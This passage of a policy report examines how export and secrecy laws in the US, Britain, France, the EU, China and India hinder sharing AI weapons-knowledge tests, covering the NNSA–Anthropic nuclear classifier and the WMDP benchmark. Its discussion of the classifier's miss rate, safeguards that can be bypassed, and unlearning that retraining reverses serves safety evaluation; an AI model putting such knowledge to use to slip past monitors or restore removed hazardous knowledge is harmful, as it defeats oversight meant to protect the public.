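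An informal request is also harder for outsiders to challenge. The June order had a date, a text and a legal basis, so a customer could sue and members of Congress could ask precise questions. News of the September request, and much of what is known about its withdrawal, came through anonymous officials. British testers also still depend on the developers, because companies share unreleased models with UK AISI voluntarily.

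### What a company can check about its users

Anthropic's decision to cut off Americans too shows how poorly a nationality rule suits a mass-market product. An email address, a payment card and an internet connection do not prove a user's citizenship. The company would also need to see immigration papers, because green card holders do not count as foreign persons.

Business customers add another problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that foreign employees can reach a model indirectly, through a sales platform or coding tool that sends their requests to it. The AI company may then know which customer sent a request but not which employee wrote it. The second letter avoided much of this problem by approving whole organizations, including their foreign staff.

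The June order had no exemption for allied governments, so it barred UK AISI. The problems above do not explain the bar, since Anthropic had worked with the institute only weeks earlier and could easily have confirmed who was asking. License Exception GOV probably could not help, because Lutnick required an individual license. The order covered every foreign destination as well as every foreign person, so an American working at the institute in London would also have lost access.

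Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, was astonished that an administration willing to export advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic could have applied for a license on the institute's behalf, but there is no report that it did. Given the usual wait for an export authorization, the controls would probably have ended before a license was granted. The restriction took effect within hours. Any state that hosts major developers could impose a similar one, and in October China proposed export controls on some of its own models.

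Waiting for a model's public release does not give weapons testers all the access they need. UK AISI can presumably use a released model like any other customer, but it needs special access from the developer to test one without safeguards. The June order could block that access even if every test question could legally be shared across the border.

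## Stand-in tests: the NNSA–Anthropic nuclear classifier and the WMDP benchmark

A government that cannot share its weapons questions may still be able to share something made from them. Two American projects have tried versions of this. The NNSA tested Claude models in secret, then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that the company used to build a filter for nuclear conversations. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and its partners instead wrote public questions that come close to dangerous knowledge without containing it. People without security clearances can use the results of both projects, but they largely have to trust that the shareable material resembles the secret material.

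### From secret tests to a list of warning signs

The NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, Axios reported, and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment. In such an environment, government specialists can ask questions that contain Restricted Data and compare the answers with what they know, without revealing secrets to anyone who lacks a clearance.

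After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators" that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with the company's team. The list may still be classified, and the announcement does not reproduce it. But Anthropic's staff could use it to build a classifier that labels conversations as harmful or harmless, and run it on ordinary customer traffic.

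The NNSA and Anthropic needed example conversations to test the classifier, but each had some it could not show the other, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its customers' privacy. So they used synthetic prompts. The NNSA supplied a few examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of new prompts, some harmful and some harmless. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

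### How well the classifier works

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none in a set of 80, so the test does not show that false alarms are extremely rare.

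Even a classifier with a low false alarm rate can flag mostly harmless conversations, because few people who discuss nuclear topics are trying to build a bomb. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught.

Anthropic did find false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic's system also summarizes several flagged conversations together, and this step correctly identified the news discussions as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. The company gives no detection or false alarm rate for real conversations.

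The classifier missed 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to train the classifier as well as to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the score overstates the classifier's accuracy. Anthropic's account mentions only testing, followed by refinement. Either way, the classifier and the test prompts both derive from the NNSA's guidance, so a high score shows that Anthropic turned the guidance into working software, but not that the guidance covers every dangerous conversation.

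Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, doubts that the classifier is needed. In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI*, she calls Anthropic's promise "security theater" and argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier has nothing to stop if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Progressive case suggests that withholding secrets from a model may not be enough, since Howard Morland worked out much of the hydrogen bomb's design without access to classified documents. Training data may also include leaks. Khlaaf is right, though, that the classifier doesn't show the public what Claude has learned. It labels conversations, and it would work the same way on a model that had learned no nuclear physics.

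### Who can use it abroad

Anthropic offered to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, so that other companies could build similar filters with the NNSA. The offer may not include the list of indicators, and a foreign developer that wanted it would probably need the NNSA's consent. Even if the list is unclassified, it is government information, so the rules on Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information could apply to parts of it.

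If Anthropic gave UK AISI the classifier and all the synthetic prompts, the institute could rerun the test and confirm the 94.8 percent figure, but it could not check the classifier against the NNSA's original questions and transcripts. It would have to trust that the NNSA had chosen good indicators and labeled the prompts correctly.

The classifier may also have gaps because a list of what alarms nuclear weapons experts can itself reveal what matters in a weapon. The NNSA may therefore have had to leave out its most telling indicators, which would make the classifier weakest on the most sensitive subjects. A foreign user could not find out which subjects those were. British nuclear scientists might be able to judge the classifier from their own knowledge, but a country without nuclear weapons would have much more trouble doing so.

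The arrangement also depends on good relations between the company and the government. In February 2026, during a dispute over limits Anthropic wanted on the military's use of Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* (Vol. 30 No. 9) that the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". It is unclear how this affected the nuclear testing.

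### What companies publish about nuclear results

Anthropic accepts that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes testing "challenging for a private company acting alone". It got a better test with the government's help, but could not publish the findings.

OpenAI described the opposite problem in its 2024 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for the o1 model. The company ran its own radiological and nuclear tests and wrote that "we did not use or access any U.S. classified information or restricted data". This limited its ability to assess some steps in making a weapon. OpenAI concluded that o1, with its safeguards on, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but warned that this conclusion was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy.

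A foreign government that reads these documents can therefore learn either the result of a limited test or that a more thorough one took place. Some companies also publish results from refusal tests. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.6 responded correctly 97.9 percent of the time when an outside company, Scale AI, tested whether it refuses radiological and nuclear requests. The result helps in judging the safeguards, but it does not show what the model could explain if someone got past them.

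### How the WMDP authors made their questions publishable

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark draws its questions from non-secret material. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released its 3,668 multiple-choice questions with the paper *The WMDP Benchmark*. Of these, 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

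The authors wanted questions whose answers would correlate with dangerous knowledge without adding to it. They used three approaches:

- A "precursor" question covers knowledge that someone would need earlier on. For example, a person who wants to design a new virus would first have to understand published research on making existing viruses more dangerous.
- A "neighbor" question covers a topic close to the sensitive one. Questions on chemical synthesis vary widely in how dangerous they are, so the authors chose some near the boundary.
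- A "component" question covers one part of a larger task, such as the part of a cyberweapon that triggers it.

They then removed sensitive material. The authors immediately dropped any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Most of the concerns involved biology and chemistry, so two more experts reviewed each question in those fields. The authors also left out some subjects, such as additional information on how to release a pandemic agent. Finally, outside lawyers assessed whether publication would comply with the EAR and the ITAR. Their opinion does not bind the agencies that enforce these rules, but few AI tests seem to have had such a review.

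Publishing the questions has a large legal benefit because it can qualify them for the "published" and "public domain" exclusions from the export rules. Anyone can install the benchmark from Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a page in a British government library of AI tests. An American company can discuss these questions with a Chinese employee or a Brazilian UN official, but it would need a license to show either of them a private toxin question.

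Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear questions. Writing nuclear questions the same way would be riskier, because Restricted Data stays classified even after it is published. Officials might also classify the whole collection, because it would bring together facts chosen for their closeness to weapon design.

### Whether WMDP still separates models

In 2024, WMDP scores differed clearly between models. On the biology questions, where guessing would score 25 percent, the small open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5 percent, the larger Yi-34B scored 76.3 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 81.6 percent. SpaceXAI's results for two much newer models, tested without their usual safeguards, show how far scores have risen since.

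| Subject | Questions | GPT-4 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | 81.6% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| Chemistry | 408 | 59.7% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | 51.8% | 83.2% | 90.1% |

The GPT-4 scores may come from an earlier draft of the benchmark, since an appendix to the paper lists 4,157 questions. The difference is unlikely to matter much for gaps this large.

Grok 4.6 scored slightly lower than Grok 4.5 in biology and chemistry. With this many questions, differences of one or two points could easily be chance, so the benchmark no longer shows which model knows more about either subject. It detected an improvement in cybersecurity, but Grok 4.6 has now reached 90 percent there as well.

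Other biology tests have had the same problem. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that models quickly approached perfect scores on most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk, including WMDP's biology section, and clearly outscored human experts. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a study for the research organization RAND by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), finds that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, but a set of harder ones still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, bear on real-world risk, so a stand-in test can stop being useful just as models start to improve at the tasks that matter.

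WMDP is more useful for ruling out danger than for confirming it. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working plan. Many of the biology questions come from open-access papers, so a model may also have memorized the answers. SpaceXAI seems to accept this, because it places Grok 4.6 below the company's own danger thresholds despite the model's score of 90 percent in biology. A treaty that used WMDP to decide which models to restrict would have the same difficulty, because a leading model's high score would not show whether it was dangerous.

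The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the harder stand-ins, measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments and excludes overtly hazardous material. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 52 percent, higher than any human expert who took the test. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent, though the test conditions may have differed. Scores can still rise, but because models already outscore the experts, it is hard to know what a further ten points would mean for someone trying to make a weapon.

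### Does the public test track the private one?

Li and colleagues checked whether their public questions could stand in for more dangerous ones. They tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on 122 biology questions that they had removed as too sensitive. Each model was about as accurate on these private questions as on the public ones.

They then tried "unlearning", or altering a trained model so that it loses knowledge of a subject. Their method cut Yi-34B's score on the public biology questions from 76.3 to 30.9 percent, close to chance. Its score on the private questions fell to a similar level, and the same happened with Zephyr-7B. This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that removing the public knowledge also removed much of the private knowledge. The method would not protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because further training can restore the lost knowledge,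 as it did in a separate experiment on cybersecurity.

The evidence is still thin because it comes from only two models, each tested before and after unlearning, and both are far weaker than current ones. The private questions were also multiple choice and came from the same project. The result supports the claim that one set of biology questions can predict scores on another, but it provides little evidence about whether either set predicts a model's ability to guide someone through laboratory work. The chemistry questions had no comparable check. The relationship may also no longer hold, because a test on which every leading model scores about 90 percent can't predict which of them would do better on a secret one.

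A foreign institute could not easily repeat the check because the 122 questions were withheld. The "published" exclusion therefore does not cover them, and some might need an export license. The holder of a secret test could help by running both tests on each new generation of models and announcing how closely the scores agree. Other states would still have to trust the holder, unless something like the information barriers used in nuclear arms control let them confirm the result.

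### Tiers of access to pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes tiers of access, instead of publication or complete secrecy, for biological data that could give an AI model dangerous abilities. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor, also co-wrote the earlier study of how export controls affect biosecurity testing. The proposal covers data for training models, not test questions, and applies only to data that scientists have yet to create.

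| Biosecurity Data Level | What it covers | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, or optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or escape detection | Accredited identity |
| 3 | How viruses that may infect humans spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
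| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

The case for the proposal rests on experiments with biological AI models. When developers left certain viral data out of training, their models did noticeably worse on tasks involving those viruses. Further training on viruses that infect humans improved one such model's predictions about them. Bloomfield and colleagues still describe the levels as hypotheses, because some models can predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone. If that holds more widely, data in the lower levels could be more dangerous than the scheme assumes.

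For the upper tiers they recommend "trusted research environments", which medical researchers already use for patient records. Researchers send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and they receive only results that have passed a check. An independent board of experts would write the classification rules. Scientists would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal them. The Atomic Energy Act gives a private author of a nuclear question neither of these protections.

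The same setup could hold test items. A foreign institute would send a model to the secure computer, which would run the test, keep the transcript and release only the score. Nobody at the institute would read a question, so the institute would have a good argument that it had received no controlled information. But the developer would have to trust the host with its model, and sending the model's weights across a border could itself require a license. The score also wouldn't help the institute judge whether the questions were any good.

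If the institute's staff need to read the items, tiers help much less. Bloomfield and colleagues would grant access according to a researcher's identity and purpose, but US export rules would still restrict access by nationality. Tiers could also add to the legal barriers, because restricted data would lose the "published" exclusion, and perhaps the one for fundamental research. A foreign researcher might then need a license for data that scientists would otherwise have published. A government that adopted the tiers would need to change its export rules at the same time, for example by letting approval for a tier also serve as an export authorization.

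*BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biology questions models refuse, recommends a similar scheme for models' answers. Verified scientists with institutional oversight could get some answers that the public could not, while models would refuse the most restricted content to almost everyone. Neighboring fields have systems that verify users through their institutions, but according to *BioTIER*, nobody has used them systematically for AI biosecurity.

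Bloomfield and colleagues think their framework can last only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Otherwise, researchers could produce the data wherever the rules are loosest, and open data crosses borders easily. They expect agreement to be difficult but possible, because no country gains from the spread of these abilities. For test items, states would also have to recognize each other's approvals, so that a scientist cleared in London would not have to seek clearance again in Washington.

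## How Britain, France, the European Union, China and India restrict the same material

American law is unusual in treating a private physicist's deduction as secret from the moment it exists. Britain, France, the European Union, China and India mostly reserve secrecy for official information. They restrict private information through export controls and offenses that depend on what a disclosure might lead to. Anyone who wants to share an AI weapons test needs to know whether each place's law covers questions that a company wrote itself, whether it restricts sharing based on the recipient's nationality or only restricts transfers across the border, how heavy the penalty is, and who can give permission.

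### Britain

The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects government information and applies mainly to Crown servants, including civil servants, and to government contractors. UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Act covers what its staff learn at work. A company that writes test questions from published literature and has no government contract is normally outside the Act, unless someone leaks official information to it.

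The Act protects several kinds of information, and a test item could fall under more than one. "Defence" includes the weapons of Britain's own armed forces, so it would cover a question about British warheads. A question about how a terrorist might make a toxin fits that category less well, but another section covers information whose disclosure would be likely to result in a crime. Under that section, the prosecution does not have to prove any other damage.

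A third section covers information received in confidence from other states. If CAISI lends UK AISI a test in confidence, a British official who passes it to France without authority could commit an offense even if the test contains nothing secret about weapons. The prosecution would have to show likely damage, but the Act lets a court infer that from the material's confidentiality.

The maximum sentence is two years. An official may disclose information "in accordance with his official duty", so the British government can choose to share its own tests without a treaty. However, it cannot freely pass on American nuclear secrets it holds under its 1958 agreement with the United States.

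Britain's Atomic Energy Act 1946, passed in the same year as its American namesake, is older and less familiar but comes closer to the born-secret doctrine. Section 11 makes it an offense for anyone to communicate information that they know describes an atomic energy plant, how it works or a process used in it, unless the minister consents or the recipient is authorized. The section covers proposed plants as well as existing ones, and it applies even if no official has classified the information. A private engineer who writes a question about a proposed enrichment plant could therefore break the law by showing it to a colleague in the same room.

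The British section is milder than the American doctrine in two respects. It does not apply to information that has lawfully reached the public, and the minister is not supposed to refuse consent if the information does not matter for defense. The section's wording also describes factories more naturally than bombs. The Act defines "plant" broadly enough to include equipment and appliances, so a prosecutor could try to apply the section to a warhead, but that would be a strained reading. The maximum sentence is five years.

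The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 added two offenses that cover private authors, each with a maximum sentence of seven years. One applies to a person who discloses something that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. The other enforces ministerial regulations from 2004 on information about uranium enrichment. The Act also allows life imprisonment for anyone who helps another person develop a nuclear weapon, and having "reason to believe" that one's conduct will help is enough. A tester who sends questions to an allied institute faces little risk from this last offense, but one who posts a good enrichment question online might have to consider the other two.

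Export control is the main obstacle for chemical and biological items. The Export Control Act 2002 and the order that implements it require a license to send listed technology out of the country, whether by email or on paper. They have no general deemed-export rule like the American one, so a company in London can normally show a private toxin question to a Chinese or Brazilian employee in the same office. It needs a license only if it knows or suspects that the information is for a weapons program abroad, or once the employee takes the question back to their home country.

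The rules on technical assistance (training, advice and other practical help) also depend on whether a weapons use is suspected. Immigration rules, however, do depend on nationality. Researchers from non-exempt countries need a security certificate from the Foreign Office before starting certain sensitive work in Britain.

Knowingly evading Britain's export rules can lead to ten years in prison. The Export Control Joint Unit issues licenses, including standing ones that cover many dual-use exports to close partners. Standing licenses don't cover the most sensitive items, and information on turning an agent into a weapon comes under the stricter military list.

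### France

Article 413-9 of the French Penal Code protects information related to national defense only if it has been the subject of "classification measures". A test question that a private company writes from open sources is therefore not secret until an authority classifies it. A person who holds classified information because of their job and discloses it faces up to seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000. Anyone else who discloses it faces up to five years in prison.

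A different article, 411-6, covers private information. Anyone who gives a foreign power, company or organization information that could harm the "fundamental interests of the nation" faces up to 15 years in prison. The information need not be classified, and it may be harmful only when combined. The article has no exception for allies. A French developer could argue that a British institute's knowledge of a test harms no French interest, and would probably be right, but prosecutors could read the article differently when the subject is nuclear.

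French secrecy rules can restrict access by nationality as well as by clearance. Officials may mark a document "Spécial France", which keeps it from foreign states, international organizations and foreign nationals. For other classified material, a foreign recipient generally needs a clearance and a reason to know, and the recipient's government needs a security agreement with France. The Prime Minister's defense and security secretariat (SGDSN) oversees this system. It also helps run INESIA, which coordinates French work on AI evaluation, so French testers have easy access to the authority that oversees classified material.

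France's Heritage Code has a stricter rule. France eventually opens most public archives, even those with military secrets, but Article L.213-2 permanently closes those that could spread information for designing, making, using or locating nuclear, biological, chemical or comparable weapons. This permanent restriction, like Restricted Data, depends on a document's content.

But the rule covers only public archives, meaning the records of the state and of bodies carrying out public tasks. It would cover a weapons test written by a French public laboratory but not one written by a private company. The article also governs only who may consult archives, and does not itself stop the state from sharing a live test with another government. In practice, it limits later scrutiny, because a historian or a future treaty inspector could never use the ordinary archive procedure to check how a French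 public test had worked.

France also lets sensitive research sites become "restricted zones", where everyone, French or foreign, needs approval before getting access to the work, including remotely. The rules apply to private laboratories that volunteer for them or work with the state. An AI company that hosted weapons testing in such a zone would have a lawful way to screen its foreign specialists, but the review can take about two months.

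### The European Union

France shares its dual-use export rules with the other 26 EU member states. Regulation 2021/821 covers technology on a common list when someone sends it out of the Union, makes it available electronically to a person outside, or reads it out over the telephone. The list includes know-how for developing or producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. As in the American rules, a test item is covered only if it contains the know-how specifically responsible for the controlled result. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt. Testing an AI model for weapons knowledge has a practical aim, so it probably does not qualify as basic research.

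The European Union's rule mainly restricts what leaves the Union. A laboratory in Paris can usually send a toxin item to Berlin without a license, and can show it to an Indian member of staff in Paris. The main exception for transfers between member states is a shorter list of the most sensitive goods and technology, which still need a license. The list includes most nuclear technology. It also includes ricin and saxitoxin, the two toxins that the American rules single out, though apparently not the know-how for making them.

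Under the regulation, an EU company can need authorization to give weapons-related technical assistance to a resident of a non-EU country who is visiting the Union, just as if it were sending the assistance abroad. This resembles a deemed export, but the control depends on residence rather than citizenship, so it would cover a German who lives in Shanghai and is visiting Berlin but not a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin. It also applies only when the assistance may serve a weapons program or certain military uses.

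National authorities issue the licenses, and each member state sets its own penalties. France can punish an illegal dual-use export with five years in prison. A general authorization allows many exports to Britain, the United States and several other countries, but it doesn't cover listed pathogens and toxins or the items on the shorter list.

The Union also has nuclear secrecy rules, in the Euratom Treaty of 1957. They cover information from the European Commission's nuclear research program that could harm a member state's defense if disclosed. The Commission assigns a provisional secrecy grade and notifies the member states, which have three months to respond. If they disagree, the strictest grade any of them requested applies. Only a unanimous vote of the Council, where the governments meet, can then lower it.

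Euratom's secrecy rules don't cover test questions that a company writes itself. But if scientists at the European Commission's nuclear laboratories wrote a test from their research, any one member state could keep it secret from the rest of the world. Officials who break Euratom secrecy face prosecution under the member states' secrecy laws. If a future AI treaty had a similar rule, secrets that nobody could release would gradually accumulate under it.

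The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to give regulators information. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, and the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these providers, can request their documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model through an interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing such access.

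The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary document that helps AI providers show they comply with the AI Act. Every signatory must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, among others. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model, with their test results and random samples of inputs and outputs. A sample from a bioweapons test may well be controlled information under American export rules.

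The Code lets a signatory redact what national security laws require it to redact. That protects an American company that leaves out an answer about nuclear weapons, but it is less clear whether export rules on an unclassified toxin protocol count as national security laws. The AI Act has no general exemption for foreign secrecy. It requires the Commission to keep what it receives confidential, which should reassure a company about leaks but does not replace an American export license.

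### China

Under China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, information also becomes a state secret only when an authority designates it through a legal procedure. The information must concern national security or interests, and access is restricted to a limited group for a limited time. A private company's test question does not become a state secret just because of its subject. However, the revised law requires state bodies to protect data that become secret when combined or linked, so an official bank of test questions could be a state secret even if each question is harmless on its own.

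Article 111 of China's Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets, or the broader category of "intelligence", to a foreign organization or person. In 2001, China's highest court defined intelligence as matters of national security or interest that are not public or should not be. A company's unpublished question from an AI weapons test could fit this definition even if no one has marked it secret. Sentences run up to life in prison, or death in the most extreme cases.

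China's rules on state secrets require a state body to follow special approval procedures before it gives secrets to a foreign organization or to a foreigner it employs, even inside China.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use, military and nuclear items and related technical data. "Export" includes both sending them abroad and, if the supplier is a Chinese citizen or organization, supplying them to a foreign organization or individual. The second part closely resembles the American deemed export. A Chinese biologist who shows a controlled answer to a French colleague in Shanghai may need a license.

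Since January 1, 2026, the licensing catalogue from China's Commerce Ministry, *2026 年度《两用物项和技术进出口许可证管理目录》* (2025), has listed the items that need a dual-use license. A company that exports these items without a license can be fined up to ten times the value of the transaction, and at least 500,000 yuan even if it shared the information for free. Serious cases can lead to prosecution.

Chinese export controls can also apply to items already abroad. The newsletter Geopolitechs compares a clause in China's 2024 dual-use regulations to the American rules on foreign products that contain or derive from US technology. The Chinese clause is looser because it says the ministry "may" apply its requirements to certain Chinese items overseas, not that it must. A British institute that received a Chinese test would still be wise to ask before passing it on.

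While these laws govern the test, China has also proposed controls on the AI models. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a license. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, and some of the biomedicine entries cover disease-causing microorganisms. The draft excludes AI technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers.

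Rong (2026) gives the proposed thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine South Reviews. The core technology of a large model would need a license if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- its training used at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. The third depends on other developers' models, so a model could stop being restricted because foreign companies had released better ones. Models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", a broad category of sensitive information, would also need a license.

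A smaller set of technologies could not be exported from China at all. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among them the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, and AI agents for defense and core government work. If a model falls in this group, the catalogue allows no ministry to license its transfer to a foreign tester.

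China's commerce ministry wants to control the movement of technology without restricting ordinary use. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang quote the ministry's spokesperson on how the rules would work. Installing a restricted model on a foreign organization's computers would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an app, website or programming interface would not. The American order of June 2026 took almost the opposite approach and tried to restrict use by foreigners wherever they were.

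According to Xie and Huang, open-source releases, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards would get a nearly automatic license. The ministry also promises extra help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, need to write common rules. A shared weapons test might fit one of these categories, but none of them mentions safety testing. Because of the open-source exemption, a Chinese company may find it easier to give a powerful model to the entire world than to lend it to one foreign laboratory under guard. American export rules create the same incentive to publish test questions rather than share them privately.

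The draft seems aimed more at corporate deals than at laboratories. Rong traces much of it to Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026.

Since the day of the announcement, exporters have had an interim duty to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take over its owner. They must also register whenever the ministry tells them to. When registering, they report the recipient, destination, purpose and price. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete. A developer that sends restricted model weights to a foreign institute would probably be licensing their use abroad, so it should register even if it charges nothing. Registration is less demanding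 than a license because the announcement does not require the ministry's approval.

The comment period ended on November 15, and no final catalogue had been reported by early December. If the draft follows the usual pattern, it will probably become law without large changes. The ministry says it had already consulted major companies, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes an earlier revision of the same catalogue, on battery and gallium technology, which also went through public comment before the ministry put it into force. That process took about six months in 2025.

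Once the catalogue is final, a company will need two approvals to export a restricted technology. Under the existing regulations, the authorities have 30 working days to decide whether the technology may go abroad and, after the parties sign a contract, another 15 to decide on the license. This process is too slow for most pre-release testing.

### India

In December 2025 India's Parliament passed the SHANTI Act, which replaces the country's nuclear secrecy law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and opens nuclear power to private companies. Each 1962 rule continues to apply until the government brings the corresponding provision of the new Act into force by notification.

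India's 1962 Act borrowed much of its wording on nuclear plants and processes from Britain's 1946 Act. The British offense applies automatically, but in India the central government must first issue an order restricting the information. After that, nobody, including private authors, may disclose it or try to obtain it without authority. Information that has lawfully become public is exempt. The maximum sentence is five years.

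India's SHANTI Act keeps the government's power to declare nuclear information restricted, and its Section 39 overrides the Right to Information Act, the country's freedom of information law. This power will matter more now that private companies will design and run plants, because more of the information the government can restrict will originate outside the state. If a company wrote an AI test using its own reactor or fuel data, a government order might restrict the answers.

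The second law, the Weapons of Mass Destruction and their Delivery Systems (Prohibition of Unlawful Activities) Act of 2005, covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It controls technology that the government has listed, even if a private party wrote it, but its definition of technology excludes information in the public domain.

The 2005 Act restricts transfers based on both borders and nationality. It covers transfers from India to a person or place abroad, and some transfers between foreign countries by Indian citizens. It also lets the government designate items that require permission before anyone shows, sells or transfers them to a foreigner living, visiting, studying or doing research in India. A British tester visiting Bengaluru therefore faces much the same restrictions on access to a designated item as a Canadian in Manhattan faces under US law.

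In India, a first unauthorized export can bring a fine of up to 2 million rupees, and a repeat offense can bring up to five years in prison. Making or transferring a weapon is punishable by up to life imprisonment. The Directorate General of Foreign Trade licenses most listed exports, including those concerning microorganisms and toxins, while the Department of Atomic Energy handles nuclear exports. A company that wants to share a toxin item abroad therefore has a working procedure to follow, though officials designed it for traders and manufacturers.

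### A test and a model that cannot meet

The table leaves out minor offenses and gives the rules most likely to matter for a test item.

| Jurisdiction | Does the law cover private weapons information? | Nationality or border? | Main penalties | Who can authorize sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes for nuclear plants, enrichment and listed technology; mostly no under the Official Secrets Act | Mainly the border; the nuclear offenses also apply at home | 2 years for official secrets, 5 to 7 for nuclear information, 10 for exports | Ministers; Export Control Joint Unit |
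| France | Not as a defense secret until an official classifies it; yes if disclosure to a foreign body would harm fundamental interests | Both: the border for exports, nationality for "Spécial France" | 7 years for a holder of secrets, 15 for harmful disclosure to a foreign body | The SGDSN and ministries; the export authority |
| European Union | Yes for listed technology; no under Euratom secrecy | The border; residence for some technical assistance | Set by each member state; separate AI Act fines for withholding information | National export authorities; the Council for Euratom secrets |
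| China | Yes for controlled items, and possibly as "intelligence" | Both | Up to life, or death in extreme cases, for secrets and intelligence; large fines for exports | The Commerce Ministry; secrecy authorities for state secrets |
| India | Yes for listed technology, and for nuclear information once the government restricts it | Both | 5 years under the 1962 nuclear law; fines, then prison, for exports | Directorate General of Foreign Trade; Department of Atomic Energy |

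Each state's rules allow some sharing, but two states' rules combined can prevent it entirely. For example, an American institute might want to run a private test about ricin on a closed Chinese model. A realistic candidate, given by Rong, is ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters and does not qualify for the open-source exemption.

The institute could ask the Chinese developer for the model. Under the draft catalogue, the developer would need a license to install it in the United States, and could not get one if the model belonged to the prohibited group. The institute could instead send its questions to China over the developer's programming interface, which the Chinese draft allows. But American rules require a license to send a private ricin protocol to China, and generally rule out sending anything on turning the toxin into a weapon. Encrypting the connection would not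 help, because the developer's server has to decrypt the question. The developer would also have logs of the model's answer and of what American testers consider worth asking.

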